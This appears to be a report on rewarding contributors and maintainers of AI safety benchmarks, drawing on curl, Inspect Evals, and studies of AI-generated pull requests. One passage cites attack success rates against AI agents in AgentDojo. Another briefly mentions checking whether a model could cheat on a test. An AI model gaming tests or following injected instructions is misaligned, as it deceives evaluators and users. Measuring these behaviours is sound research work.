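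Reviewers still have to read every contribution. The maintainers of Godot (2026), an open-source game engine, report that pull requests now take less effort to make and arrive in greater numbers, but each one takes as much work to review as before and the number of reviewers hasn't changed. They also find AI submissions demoralising. Reviewers put up with tedious work partly because they are teaching someone who may become a maintainer, and they lose this reward if the newcomer passes their comments to an AI.

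*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular code repositories and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output, by the end of July 2026. The monthly number rose from 50 in October 2025 to 342 in May 2026 and then levelled off. The labelled pull requests came from only 76 repositories, two of which accounted for 42 percent of them. The true number is probably much higher, since many maintainers close bad submissions without labelling them. Some of the rise may reflect maintainers' growing use of the label.

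### What ending a bounty did for curl

Curl is an open-source program that transfers data on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, recounts in *The pressure* and earlier posts on daniel.haxx.se that the project began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. More than 15 percent of reports used to describe real flaws, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 percent as people sent in AI-written accounts of flaws that didn't exist. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

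Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and 15 to 16 percent of them were real. At those rates, the maintainers were confirming at least six times as many flaws as in 2025, without paying for any of them.

We can't tell from this case how much harm the bounty did, but it does show that plenty of good reports can arrive without one. Stenberg suspected that the money had attracted the junk, but when someone asked him what had changed, he replied as bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had also seen no similar flood.

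Good reports also caused problems, because each takes hours or days to assess, and better ones take longer (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, partly so that outsiders can help assess them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). A benchmark could also ask for public reports of faults in its published items, but not in its hidden items.

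Even correct reports may not be worth much. In November, Anthropic's automatic scanner sent the curl project 45 supposed security flaws. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that five were real security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Although 41 of the 45 pointed to a real problem, most were so trivial that Stenberg may reconsider taking part. A benchmark that pays the same for every confirmed error will get many corrections of trivial errors, such as misplaced commas.

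Duplicate reports are another problem. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long credited $2.56 to the first person to find an error in some of his books, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026). In *Moratorium* (2026), Knuth announced that he would not look at reports sent after 25 November until he had updated his list of known errors, because the vast majority of recent reports were duplicates. A benchmark's organiser should therefore keep a current public list of known faults before offering even a small reward for new ones.

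### Should a benchmark accept AI-assisted work?

In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues against ignoring AI-assisted reports. He writes that AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months, and that the reports were typically correct, though far too long. Refusing them would leave real flaws in place. The same applies to a safety benchmark, where a wrong scoring standard does as much harm whether a person or an AI finds it.

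Test items need more caution than error reports. An AI system that wrongly classifies a dangerous dose as safe may write that mistake into the scoring standard, and similar systems would then pass. This is a good reason to ask contributors which model they used and to have an independent expert decide the correct answer.

Many software projects have taken this middle course. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular repositories. Of these, 78 percent allow AI help, 51 percent require contributors to disclose it, and 74 percent require a person to take part in the work. But disclosure depends on contributors' honesty. Only 14 percent of the slop submissions that Raskin and colleagues found came with a disclosure, although some of the projects that received them may not have asked for one.

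Reviewers seem to care more about whether someone stands behind the work than about whether AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, and AI authorship alone was not a reason for them to reject a submission. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence that it works, and a person who will answer questions and fix it later. With newcomers, they gave more weight to how the person behaved during the review than to an impressive profile. Respondents were describing what they would do, and tired reviewers may be less fair in practice.

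### Vouching, limits and deposits

Some projects now check the person before the work. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, uses a system that *Vouch* (mitchellh) describes as experimental. Ghostty's rules require first-time contributors to explain in their own words what they want to change, and a maintainer then decides whether to vouch for them. The software automatically closes pull requests from anyone who hasn't been vouched for. Projects can also share their lists of trusted and denounced people.

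This takes a maintainer a minute instead of an hour. But it favours people who already know someone, and an unfair denunciation in one project could count against someone in other projects. Godot's maintainers have a milder rule that people with three or fewer accepted pull requests need permission before adding a new feature. They can still earn trust by fixing bugs and improving documentation. A benchmark could similarly let anyone report errors but ask new contributors to propose an item in two sentences before writing it.

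Projects can limit quantity directly. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the curl project now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. People can still contribute a lot over a year, but they have to finish one request before opening a third. A similar limit would stop someone from sending a benchmark 40 weak items at once. It would do little about many strangers sending one each, which seems to be the more common problem. The 1,786 pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' data came from 1,074 people, and the typical person had sent one.

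A deposit affects those people too. Suppose a benchmark pays $50 for each accepted item and keeps the deposit for each rejected one. Someone whose AI-written items have a 5 percent chance of acceptance expects to earn $2.50 per item before the deposit, at almost no cost. A $3 deposit turns this into an average loss of 35 cents per item. A careful contributor with an 80 percent chance of acceptance loses an average of 60 cents per item from the deposit and still expects to earn $39.40, before counting the time the item took.

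Stenberg has so far rejected charging people who report flaws. International payments and refunds are a lot of work, and a fee would put off some people with real findings. Three dollars also means more to a student in a poor country than to a consultant in a rich one. Wohnig and colleagues would use forfeited deposits to reward other participants, but reviewers who share in that money would gain by rejecting good items. It would be safer to return the deposit for any honest attempt, keep it only for obvious junk, and give any forfeited money to someone with no say in the decision.

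## How can the work of reviewing and maintaining be rewarded?

Someone has to review each contribution before it is added to a benchmark, and someone has to keep it working for years afterwards. More contributions therefore require more reviewers and maintainers, whose work earns little credit. The best-documented case is Inspect Evals, where paid maintainers gave volunteers fast, useful reviews but struggled to secure enough money. Naming reviewers is easy, but there is little evidence on how well it works. Credit systems, in which people earn the right to submit by reviewing, might suit regular contributors, but they are still proposals.

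### Why more submissions lead to a shortage of reviewers

Suppose a repository accepts five new evaluations a month. Each takes 10 hours to review and then one hour a month to maintain. The maintainers need 50 hours a month at first. After two years they have 120 evaluations and need 170 hours a month, although submissions haven't increased. These hours are made up, but real upkeep grows in the same way, because evaluations rely on other software that keeps changing.

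Reviewing earns less credit than writing an evaluation. If a reviewer spends a day discovering that the scoring is wrong, hardly anyone outside the project knows.

When contributors don't explain or test their work, they leave extra work for the reviewer, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". Even correct code can carry this debt, because the reviewer still has to verify it. AI-written submissions seem to make reviews longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

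Overloaded projects may respond by becoming less open. One maintainer quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) had stopped assigning tasks, and another had blocked contributors for the first time in the project's ten years. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 294 repositories, which found that projects accepted a share of one-time contributors' work about 18 percent lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected.

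### How Inspect Evals grew

Inspect Evals is a collection of evaluations that run on Inspect, the free testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It covers cybersecurity, safeguards and general abilities such as mathematics and coding. AISI built it with the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that many organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without peer review. More than a dozen people had contributed evaluations by the official launch in November 2024, and AISI asked for more contributions.

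Some later contributions came from organised groups of volunteers. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week cohorts in which one project manager oversaw five to ten engineers. After a week of training, each volunteer wrote a plan for turning a published benchmark into Inspect code. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began, and volunteers then checked each other's results in pairs.

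This caught misunderstandings early, when they were easy to fix, but each evaluation still needed a lot of checking. Reviewers ran leading AI models on part of it and expected scores within 5 percent of the published ones. They also read the logs to check that broken tools weren't causing failures. Larger gaps were fairly common, often because the exact original settings were unpublished. Some gaps would also arise by chance, since contributors often tested only 10 to 20 percent of the data to save money. On a sample of 100 questions with a true score of 50 percent, a correct version would be more than five points off about 27 percent of the time. When someone updated an evaluation, the manual tests had to start again.

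By mid-2025, the repository had more than 70 evaluations. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the cohorts increased contributions while maintaining quality. They don't compare the cohorts' work with other submissions, so it is hard to tell how much the format helped. The format also cost money. Open Philanthropy funded the coordination of the cohorts, and AISI paid for development and maintenance.

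### When the hours ran short

In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact appealed for $50,000 to keep maintaining Inspect Evals, which had more than 90 evaluations. Its users included AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND. Arcadia had asked AISI to fund three full-time posts, up from 1.5. Budget limits and a new requirement to cover value-added tax left Arcadia with enough for only 1.2.

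Users and contributors had complained about slow responses, so the maintainers aimed to respond to new pull requests and bug reports within three days, and to follow-up messages on pull requests within 24 hours. Past data suggested that they needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, presumably per week, to meet these targets more than 80 percent of the time, but they expected to have fewer than 45.

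The estimate left out urgent requests, any growth in submissions, and work to prevent faults, such as checking whether a model could cheat on a test. Arcadia blamed many of its users' problems on weak incentives for the original authors to do thorough quality checks. Organisations that didn't trust an evaluation had to check it themselves, which duplicated work.

Contributors were very happy with the reviews they got. One said reviews usually came within 24 hours and the maintainers kept following up until the work was finished. Another had five of six pull requests reviewed within three business days and learned from the suggestions. Arcadia had asked for these statements to support its appeal, so they probably don't represent everyone. Prompt, personal responses like these seem to encourage newcomers elsewhere.

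Arcadia got its $50,000. Two of the funders, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, commented that a larger funder should take over, because the project was worth much more than a bridging grant.

### Moving new evaluations to their authors

On 8 May 2026, the maintainers stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and add a short file to a central register so users know where to find the code and how to run it.

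Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two main reasons for the register. Evaluations need fixed versions of other software to give stable results, but with more than 120 evaluations in one package, those versions can conflict. Users also want reliable evaluations, but thoroughly checking every submission caused "unreasonable amounts of friction" and did not scale. The maintainers expected the register to prevent a change to one evaluation from breaking another and to make sharing easier.

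Checking a new entry in the Inspect Evals register now takes much less human work. According to the maintainers' guide, software first confirms that the file is valid and the code is public. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then checks that the evaluation looks runnable, matches its description and contains nothing malicious. Authors can appeal to a maintainer if they think Claude is wrong. The old standards for validity and scoring are now advice, and the maintainers plan to show users how well each evaluation meets them.

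After this change, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still welcomed fixes to the older evaluations and told contributors to expect a review in a couple of days. But the project soon began accepting pull requests only from people it had approved in advance, according to the notes for UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), released on 25 September. Anyone else who finds a fault should report it and upload logs that demonstrate it. The same rule appears in UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released in November. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the repository. The only explanation in the notes is that the maintainers will use the logs to judge a fault's severity and cause.

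| | Before 8 May 2026 | New evaluations in the register | Older code, with approved contributors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Maintainers review and look after everything | Authors look after their own code | Maintainers handle fewer outside pull requests but have to arrange more fixes |
| Credit | Author's code joins the shared package | Author keeps the code in a repository of their own | Outsiders can report a fault but can't submit the fix |
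| Quality control | Thorough checks before acceptance | Basic checks, with higher standards optional | Maintainers choose who may change the code |
| Openness | Open to all, but slow to get through | Open to all, and easier | Open for reports, closed for most code |

The register moves much of the upkeep to people who, like most of the developers Li and colleagues interviewed, may not do it. Each register entry points to a fixed version of the code, so an evaluation won't change without warning, but its faults will stay until the author fixes them. Users may also have to do more of their own checking, the duplication Arcadia had complained about.

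Thorough checks before acceptance hadn't covered everything either. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) examined 124 evaluations from a fixed version of Inspect Evals and could reconstruct past results from saved evidence for only 14. The most common problems were that nothing tied the evidence to the claim (47 cases) and that the results needed for a comparison were missing (35). The other 110 weren't necessarily broken, and many could still produce new results, but nobody could check their old ones.

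Such records can let researchers check whether a ranking depends on the scoring method. Qin and Tong had the saved outcomes of attacks on AI agents for the SafeBench winner AgentDojo, so they could score them in several ways. By the published method, attacks succeeded 20.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2 percent against GPT-4o-mini. Under a different rule, which depends on whether the agent also did its job, the order reversed, with figures of 32.0 and 19.7 percent. Claude 3.5 did best under both rules. A benchmark could require contributors to upload their full logs with their results, since this takes little effort at the time and is often impossible later.

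### Paying maintainers

The Inspect Evals figures give a rough idea of what maintenance costs. AISI's contract was worth £53,000 for three months, and Arcadia wanted £90,000 for the same period to staff the project properly. For 90 evaluations, that is about £2,400 to £4,000 per evaluation per year. Some of the money paid for reviewing new submissions and managing staff, so upkeep alone cost less. Still, maintaining an evaluation for a few years could cost as much as the £3,000 to £15,000 that the UK bounty offered for building one, so a funder who pays only for new tests leaves a large part of the cost uncovered.

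Paying reviewers also lets a project promise a response time. It can ask a contractor to answer within three days, but can hardly demand this of a volunteer with a full-time job. Volunteering can also be a way into the field. Matt Fisher joined Arcadia's engineering group as a volunteer in July 2024 and became the main senior engineer on Inspect Evals, under contract, in January 2025.

Another volunteer describes a similar motive in *fit testing ai benchmarking*. He spent three weeks adding a moral reasoning evaluation to Inspect Evals to find out whether the work suited him as a new career. He expected maintaining a framework to be more interesting than writing evaluations for it. Maintenance may therefore be more attractive than its reputation suggests, at least when it could lead to a job.

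Short grants are a weaker solution. In *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, Duong reports seven months of work on Inspect and related projects, five of them unpaid. His two $10,000 grants averaged less than $3,000 a month over the whole period, and he said it would take roughly $15,000 a month to replace an industry salary. He completed 56 pull requests, including 25 for Inspect Evals, and was asking for another $10,000 while he looked for longer-term funding.

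Duong gave priority to features and bugs in Inspect itself, and worked on open issues in Inspect Evals when he was blocked or had nothing else to do. This was sensible, since he had listed building career capital among his goals, and the new features were useful. But if a benchmark needs repairs, its funders should pay for repairs specifically, with a contract long enough that the maintainer doesn't have to spend half of it looking for the next one.

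The organisations that use a benchmark most are the obvious ones to ask to fund this work, although each may be tempted to let others pay. If a few large users each paid a modest annual fee, a late payment from one would do less damage than a cut to a single government contract.

### Crediting reviewers by name

Projects often name their authors but not their reviewers. Batzner and colleagues recognise "community reviewers" as a separate role in Every Eval Ever, but the contributions they list are results, software and proposals for changing the format. It isn't clear whether a person could earn co-authorship through reviewing alone. In their paper on Inspect Evals, Abbas and colleagues thank four maintainers and project managers by name and the other contributors as a group.

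A benchmark's organiser could instead print the reviewers' names on each release, next to the number of items they checked and the faults they found. This would give reviewers something to show an employer. It might also make them more careful, because their names would be on any item that turned out to be wrong. For dangerous or hidden items, the organiser could confirm a reviewer's work in a letter without revealing what they reviewed.

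In academic publishing, services such as Publons and ReviewerCredits already record people's reviews. Zhong (2026) argues in *Position*, a paper on reviewing in machine learning, that badges have much less influence than rewards that affect people's own submissions. This is Zhong's opinion, not a measured result. A 2015 analysis of peer review in medicine, which Zhong cites, found that no incentive, financial or otherwise, had been shown to work on its own, and favoured a combination.

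Letting contributors rate their reviewers is riskier, because people tend to give bad ratings to reviewers who criticise their work. Kim and colleagues proposed showing authors only a review's summary and list of strengths until they have rated it. Zhong objects that the quality of a review depends mostly on its criticisms, and that reviewers could exaggerate the strengths to earn a better rating. Benchmark maintainers have even more reason to be careful, since lenient reviewers could let a faulty safety test through. Another reviewer or a maintainer would be a better judge than the contributor whose item is under review.

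### Earning the right to submit

Some machine learning conferences already require authors to review other people's papers. Zhong argues that compulsory reviewing produces rushed work, because some authors are unwilling or lack the right expertise. The usual punishment, rejecting the reviewer's own paper, is also too severe for ordinary bad reviews, and reviewers who are merely lazy don't face it. In 2025, CVPR, a major computer vision conference, rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because reviewers among their authors had abandoned their duties or submitted extremely poor reviews.

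Zhong proposes a points system shared across conferences. A normal review might earn 1 point, an emergency review 2, and an award for outstanding reviewing 3 more. People could spend 5 points to skip a reviewing assignment, 50 to get an extra expert opinion on their own paper, or 100 on free conference registration. These numbers are only illustrations, and a hundred ordinary reviews would be too many to require for one free registration. Authors would also deposit about 10 points for each submission and get them back if the paper was accepted or was at least a fair attempt.

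A refundable fee discourages junk but doesn't produce many reviews by itself, because someone who has earned 10 points and always submits decent work can reuse them forever. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) suggests "evaluate-to-publish", a stricter exchange designed for AI research agents. The people or organisations that run the agents earn credits for adequate reviews, and each submission uses up credits in proportion to the evaluation it needs.

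The price in credits has to match the amount of review. Suppose a benchmark receives 100 items, each item needs three reviews, and each review earns one credit.

| Price of submitting an item | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 credit | Authors need to do only 100 of the 300 reviews |
| 3 credits | Authors need to do exactly 300 reviews |
| 5 credits | The 300 credits earned pay for only 60 items in the next round |

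Even if the number of credits is set correctly, people could write token reviews to collect them. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, which is practical if the organiser checks only a sample. Suppose an honest review takes an hour and a token one takes five minutes, so cheating saves 55 minutes. If the organiser checks one review in five and always recognises a bad one, the penalty must be worth more than 275 minutes of work to make cheating unprofitable, or about five credits including the one the review earned. Zhong would also limit how many reviews each person can do for points, and let the other reviewers and the editor deduct points for bad reviews if they agree almost unanimously. The reviewer could appeal.

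Friends could also collude by approving each other's work or passing credits around. Zhong would ban transfers and sales of points. Only a paper's lead authors could spend them on certain privileges, so that a group couldn't appoint one person to collect points and add that person's name to every paper. These rules don't stop two experts from reviewing each other leniently, which is a particular problem in a small field. An organiser can assign reviewers at random and have someone outside the field check part of their work, but an outsider may miss the subtlest faults.

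Newcomers start with no credits and may not know how to review. Zhong suggests giving them some credits and a protected period in which mistakes carry only small penalties. But if every new account received credits, people would have a reason to open many accounts, so whoever runs the benchmark would need to check newcomers' identities. Törnberg suggests holding a lasting, identifiable operator responsible for each agent's work.

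Neither Zhong nor Törnberg reports results for their proposal. Zhong argues that nobody can rerun a conference under different rules, though a benchmark could try a credit system in only some of its working groups. Törnberg proposes experiments with AI agents and runs MoltJournal, a journal for them that uses these ideas. Törnberg acknowledges that agents may respond to incentives differently from people, so even a successful trial there would be weak evidence that the ideas would work with volunteers.

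A benchmark is also less able than a conference to require reviews from contributors. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received more than 21,000 valid submissions in 2025, and researchers need such publications for their careers. Someone who has written a safety benchmark can publish it elsewhere. Many contributors also won't come back to use their credits. In one study that Rahman and colleagues cite, casual contributors made up 49 percent of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote less than 2 percent of the changes. Making them review three items before they could submit one would probably drive most of them away. Requiring credits for error reports would be worse, because maintainers need to learn about the benchmark's faults.

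Regular contributors are better suited to exchanging reviews. The Inspect Evals cohorts used a simple version without credits, in which pairs of volunteers checked each other's evaluations and a manager oversaw them. A benchmark could likewise ask a company that submits 50 items at once to review other contributors' items, but let a nurse who has spotted one wrong dose report it without reviewing anything.

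## How should an organiser choose a reward scheme and test it?

The best reward depends on which work a benchmark is short of, so an organiser should find that out before spending anything. Testing the reward is harder, because most benchmarks have too few contributors for a test to detect a small increase in how many return.

The example here is an invented benchmark that tests whether chatbots give dangerous advice about medicines and household chemicals. It has 200 active contributors, one part-time maintainer and £60,000 a year to cover both the maintainer's pay and any rewards.

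### Finding the scarce work

Complaints are a good place to start. After the complaints about slow responses at Inspect Evals, contributors proposed the new targets, according to Manifund's *inspect evals*. But complaints don't show how many hours are missing, so the organiser also checks last year's records.

| Work in a year | Needed | Done | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable new items | 200 | 200 | None |
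| Items about unfamiliar dangers, included above | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Expert checks, two per item | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| Maintainer's hours for sorting, repairs and replies | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |

More ordinary items would make things worse. Each one needs two checks, and the queue already grows by 120 items a year.

The organiser should also check how much each contributor does. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, had 105 contributors, but five of them, all students, submitted 434 questions. If a handful of people do most of the work here too, she can ask them what would keep them contributing. Losing one of them would matter more than a small change in the average contribution.

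### Splitting the money

| Line | Amount | Reason | Main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer, 20 hours a week at £33 an hour | £33,000 | Closes the 300-hour gap | Bounties for repairs, which a maintainer would still have to review |
| 240 expert checks at £60 | £14,400 | Stops the queue growing | Accepting only 80 new items a year, which volunteers can check |
| 60 blind rechecks at £60 | £3,600 | Shows how many faults got through | Waiting for users to report faults |
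| Three commissions of £1,000 | £3,000 | Buys nine items about unfamiliar dangers | One £3,000 prize |
| Computing time | £3,000 | Lets people without an employer test their items | Free credits from AI companies, which would tie the benchmark to the firms it tests |
| Reserve | £3,000 | Pays for promised work if a reward ends early | 50 more checks |

The maintainer's pay rate is the weakest assumption. Judging by Arcadia Impact's figures for Inspect Evals, the same hours on that project would cost at least £60,000. If the organiser can't find anyone cheaper, she will have to accept far fewer items.

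Academic journals provide some evidence on paying for checks. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* describes a biology journal that pays £220 per manuscript, but only for reviews that are on time and good enough. Average review times fell from more than seven weeks to just over five working days. The reviewers had agreed in advance to work quickly, so payment may not explain the whole drop. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) reports that offering $250 at a medical journal only modestly raised the share of invited reviewers who finished a review, and found no difference in quality. Checking one test item takes less time than reviewing a manuscript, so £60 for about an hour seems reasonable.

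The organiser could pay a retainer instead. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) describes the biology journal's pilot, which paid a retainer of £600 a quarter for up to three manuscripts. That is £200 per manuscript in a quarter with three, but £600 in a quarter with only one, so payment per check is safer for a small budget. The fee should be the same whether the checker accepts or rejects the item, and a few planted faults will show which checkers are actually reading the items.

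Volunteers might resent doing 160 checks for nothing while others are paid for 240. The organiser could make the paid job different by letting volunteers choose what they check and when, while requiring paid checkers to take a batch of the oldest items and finish it within two weeks. Anyone qualified could apply for a batch. If every volunteer switched to paid work, the money for checks plus the reserve would buy 290 checks, enough for 145 items, and the organiser would have to lower her target.

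The organiser pays nothing for ordinary items, since enough arrive already and payment would only attract more. People who write them can instead earn co-authorship of the benchmark's yearly paper, as can anyone who completes a set amount of checking or repair. The three commissions go to people whose short proposals look promising, so nobody writes three difficult items unpaid. At the bounty rates the British government has offered, £1,000 would not buy a whole new test, but it might buy the first few prompts on a new subject.

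### What to show in public

The organiser publishes one alphabetical list of everyone who has reached the threshold for co-authorship. It shows each person's accepted items, checks, confirmed error reports and help for newcomers, but not payments.

The main alternative is a contributor leaderboard like the one Wohnig and colleagues propose. It might motivate a few competitive people to do more work, but they would probably just submit more items, which are already plentiful. Subtracting a quality bar from the score would help reduce junk, but it wouldn't make anyone want to check other people's items. If the organiser later wants some competition, she could compare how quickly teams clear their queues.

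She also sends each contributor a private note twice a year listing which systems failed their items and who has used the results. This takes some of the maintainer's time but needs no separate budget.

### Credit for people and work that must stay hidden

Some contributors can't use their real names, perhaps because they work for a company whose systems the benchmark tests. Many people who report flaws in curl use pseudonyms, and Stenberg advises them on daniel.haxx.se to state how they want the project to credit them. A benchmark's organiser can ask contributors for this preference on the submission form.

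As Mushkani suggests, credit can go to a pseudonym. The organiser keeps the pseudonym the same from year to year so the contributor can build up a record. A university that hosts the project handles payments and is the only party that knows the contributor's real name. It also checks for conflicts of interest, because an anonymous contributor could otherwise steer the benchmark towards an employer's strengths. In a very small field, a detailed record could reveal who someone is, so the list should describe that person's subject only broadly.

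Other contributors can use their names but can't show their work, because an item about mixing toxic gases, for example, may be dangerous to publish. The organiser can note on the list that two experts confirmed four restricted items by a contributor, without describing the items. The organiser can also publish a digital fingerprint of each item, a code computed from its text and a long random string. Outsiders can't recover the text from the code, but the author can later show the text and the string to a trusted person to prove that the item existed when the code was published.

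Restricted items should earn no more credit than others of similar difficulty. Otherwise contributors would have a reason to make their items more hazardous than the test requires.

### What to tell contributors before they start

Contributors may want to know who is paying for a benchmark, who owns the problems and who can see them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and owns them. OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50, and Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but the agreement did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying.

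The Soohak organisers required contributors to sign a confidentiality agreement and transfer their rights to qualify for payment, and paid only after an item had passed every check. They also told contributors not to paste draft questions into public chatbots. Such terms can make sense for hidden items, but a contributor who learns of them only after writing twenty questions has little choice but to accept them.

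The organiser of the invented benchmark puts her terms on one page that people read before submitting anything. Authors keep the copyright in their items and let the benchmark use them. They agree not to publish hidden items until she retires them. She also names every funder, lists who can see hidden items and states whether anyone may train an AI system on them. Before giving a new funder access, she tells contributors and lets them withdraw items she hasn't yet used. She could lose some good items this way, but it is hard to see why people should trust her other promises without this one.

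### What to measure

| Outcome | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted work | Items, checks and repairs that pass review, per person | It rises if reviewers become less strict |
| Error rate | Share of accepted items in which a blind recheck finds a fault | Small samples hide all but large changes |
| Return after twelve weeks | Share of people who contribute in weeks 13 to 16 | One trivial fix counts as a return |
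| Unranked help | Answers to newcomers and comments on others' work, which earn no pay or rank | Private help leaves no record |

The amount of accepted work is a poor measure of a reward scheme's success on its own. Fradkin and Holtz (2021), in *More Reviews May Not Help*, studied an experiment in which Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing listings that had no reviews. The coupon produced more reviews, and bookings rose for a while, but the extra stays were shorter. Total nights and revenue didn't measurably change, and measures of the quality of stays got worse. A benchmark could likewise gain hundreds of items without becoming better at finding unsafe systems.

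The budget pays for only 60 blind rechecks. If nine of them find a fault, the estimated error rate is 15 percent, but the true rate could be from about 8 to 26 percent. Sixty rechecks are enough to detect a very high error rate, but too few to compare error rates under two different rewards.

The organiser should also choose one main outcome in advance. If she tests four independent outcomes at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is about 19 percent. If the reward is meant to keep contributors, the natural choice is whether they return after twelve weeks. She should count everyone she assigned to each group, including those who left, because missing users made the results of Wachs and colleagues' experiment harder to interpret.

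### Why 200 people are too few

Suppose 30 percent of contributors normally return, and the organiser hopes that a reward will raise this to 36 percent. She wants an 80 percent chance of detecting such a rise (the trial's power) and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the reward does nothing. If r is the return rate without the reward and s the rate with it, she needs roughly:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r(1 − r) + s(1 − s)] / (s − r)²

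The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With r = 0.30 and s = 0.36, the required sample size is 7.84 × 0.4404 / 0.0036, or about 960 people in each group.

| Return rate with the reward | Rise | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 33 percent | 3 points | About 3,750 |
| 36 percent | 6 points | About 960 |
| 40 percent | 10 points | About 350 |
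| 49 percent | 19 points | About 100 |

With 100 people in each group, the organiser could reliably detect a rise only if it was at least about 19 points, far larger than the rises from votes or awards on Stack Overflow or Wikipedia. Wachs and colleagues had about 3,300 people in each group that received votes, and even they could reliably detect a difference between one vote and two only if it was at least about 3 points.

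Running the small trial anyway could do harm. If the true rise is 6 points, she has about a 15 percent chance of detecting it. The result would be significant only if the measured gap were at least 13 points, more than twice the true effect. She might then spend next year's budget on a reward that does much less than she thinks.

### Pooling several benchmarks

Ten benchmarks of the same size could together supply the 1,920 people. Each would randomly split its own contributors, use the same reward and count returns in the same way. Comparing people within each benchmark would keep differences between the projects from distorting the result. The organisers would have to negotiate a shared design, and perhaps few safety benchmarks have 200 active contributors.

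People in a trial can affect one another (interference). Someone who sees a colleague receive an award may become discouraged and leave, which lowers the return rate in the unrewarded group and makes the award look more effective than it is. Someone who works on two benchmarks may also get the reward in one and not in the other. Wachs and colleagues limited such problems by giving votes to fewer than 2 percent of each day's new questions, but a trial that rewards half of a small community can't do the same.

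The organisers can assign each person only once across all ten projects and randomise whole teams so that close colleagues get the same treatment. Randomising teams requires a larger trial because teammates tend to behave alike. The number of people must grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × k, where m is the team size and k is the correlation between teammates' outcomes. With teams of ten and a modest correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and each group needs about 1,390 people.

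*Inspection-Guided Randomization* (2024) describes a compromise for communities that don't divide clearly into teams. Organisers generate many random splits of the contributors, score each by how much interference they expect, and choose at random among those with low scores. A simple score would be the number of pairs of regular collaborators that a split separates.

### Introducing the reward in stages

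If the organiser intends to give everyone the reward eventually, she can start it at different times for different groups. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* describes the stepped-wedge trial, in which all groups start without the treatment and then receive it in random order. The invented benchmark could divide its contributors into eight teams. After 12 weeks without the reward, two randomly chosen teams would start, then two more every 12 weeks, and the trial would end after 60 weeks.

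This lets her compare each team with its own past and spreads out the work of introducing the reward. But later periods always have more rewarded teams, so anything else that changes over the year can look like an effect of the reward. If a new AI model makes items easier to write in the autumn, accepted work will rise when most teams already have the reward. Hemming and Taljaard (2020) warn in *Reflection on modern methods* that stepped-wedge trials are therefore at greater risk of bias than trials that run both arms side by side, especially when they include only a few, very different groups. Eight teams working on different subjects would be such a case.

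Contributors who know that payment starts in March may hold back finished work in February, which would lower the earlier figures and make the reward look more effective than it is. Keeping the dates secret would prevent this, but people may need time to prepare. A rewarded team may also draw checkers away from teams whose rewards haven't started.

### Randomising tasks instead of people

The organiser has only 200 contributors, but she also has 200 new items a year and can randomly assign half to paid checkers and half to volunteers. Suppose volunteers finish checking 40 percent of items within two weeks and she hopes payment will raise this to 60 percent. By the same formula, she needs 94 items per group, so she can run this trial on her own in a year. The 100 paid items need 200 checks, which the budget covers.

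The trial would show whether payment gets items checked faster, but not whether it makes people stay. It could also overstate the benefit if checkers move from unpaid items to paid ones. Suppose every item used to wait 30 days, and now the paid half waits 10 days and the unpaid half waits 50. The comparison shows a gain of 40 days, although the average wait is still 30. The trial could also understate the benefit, because paid checkers take work off the volunteers, who may then get through the unpaid items faster.

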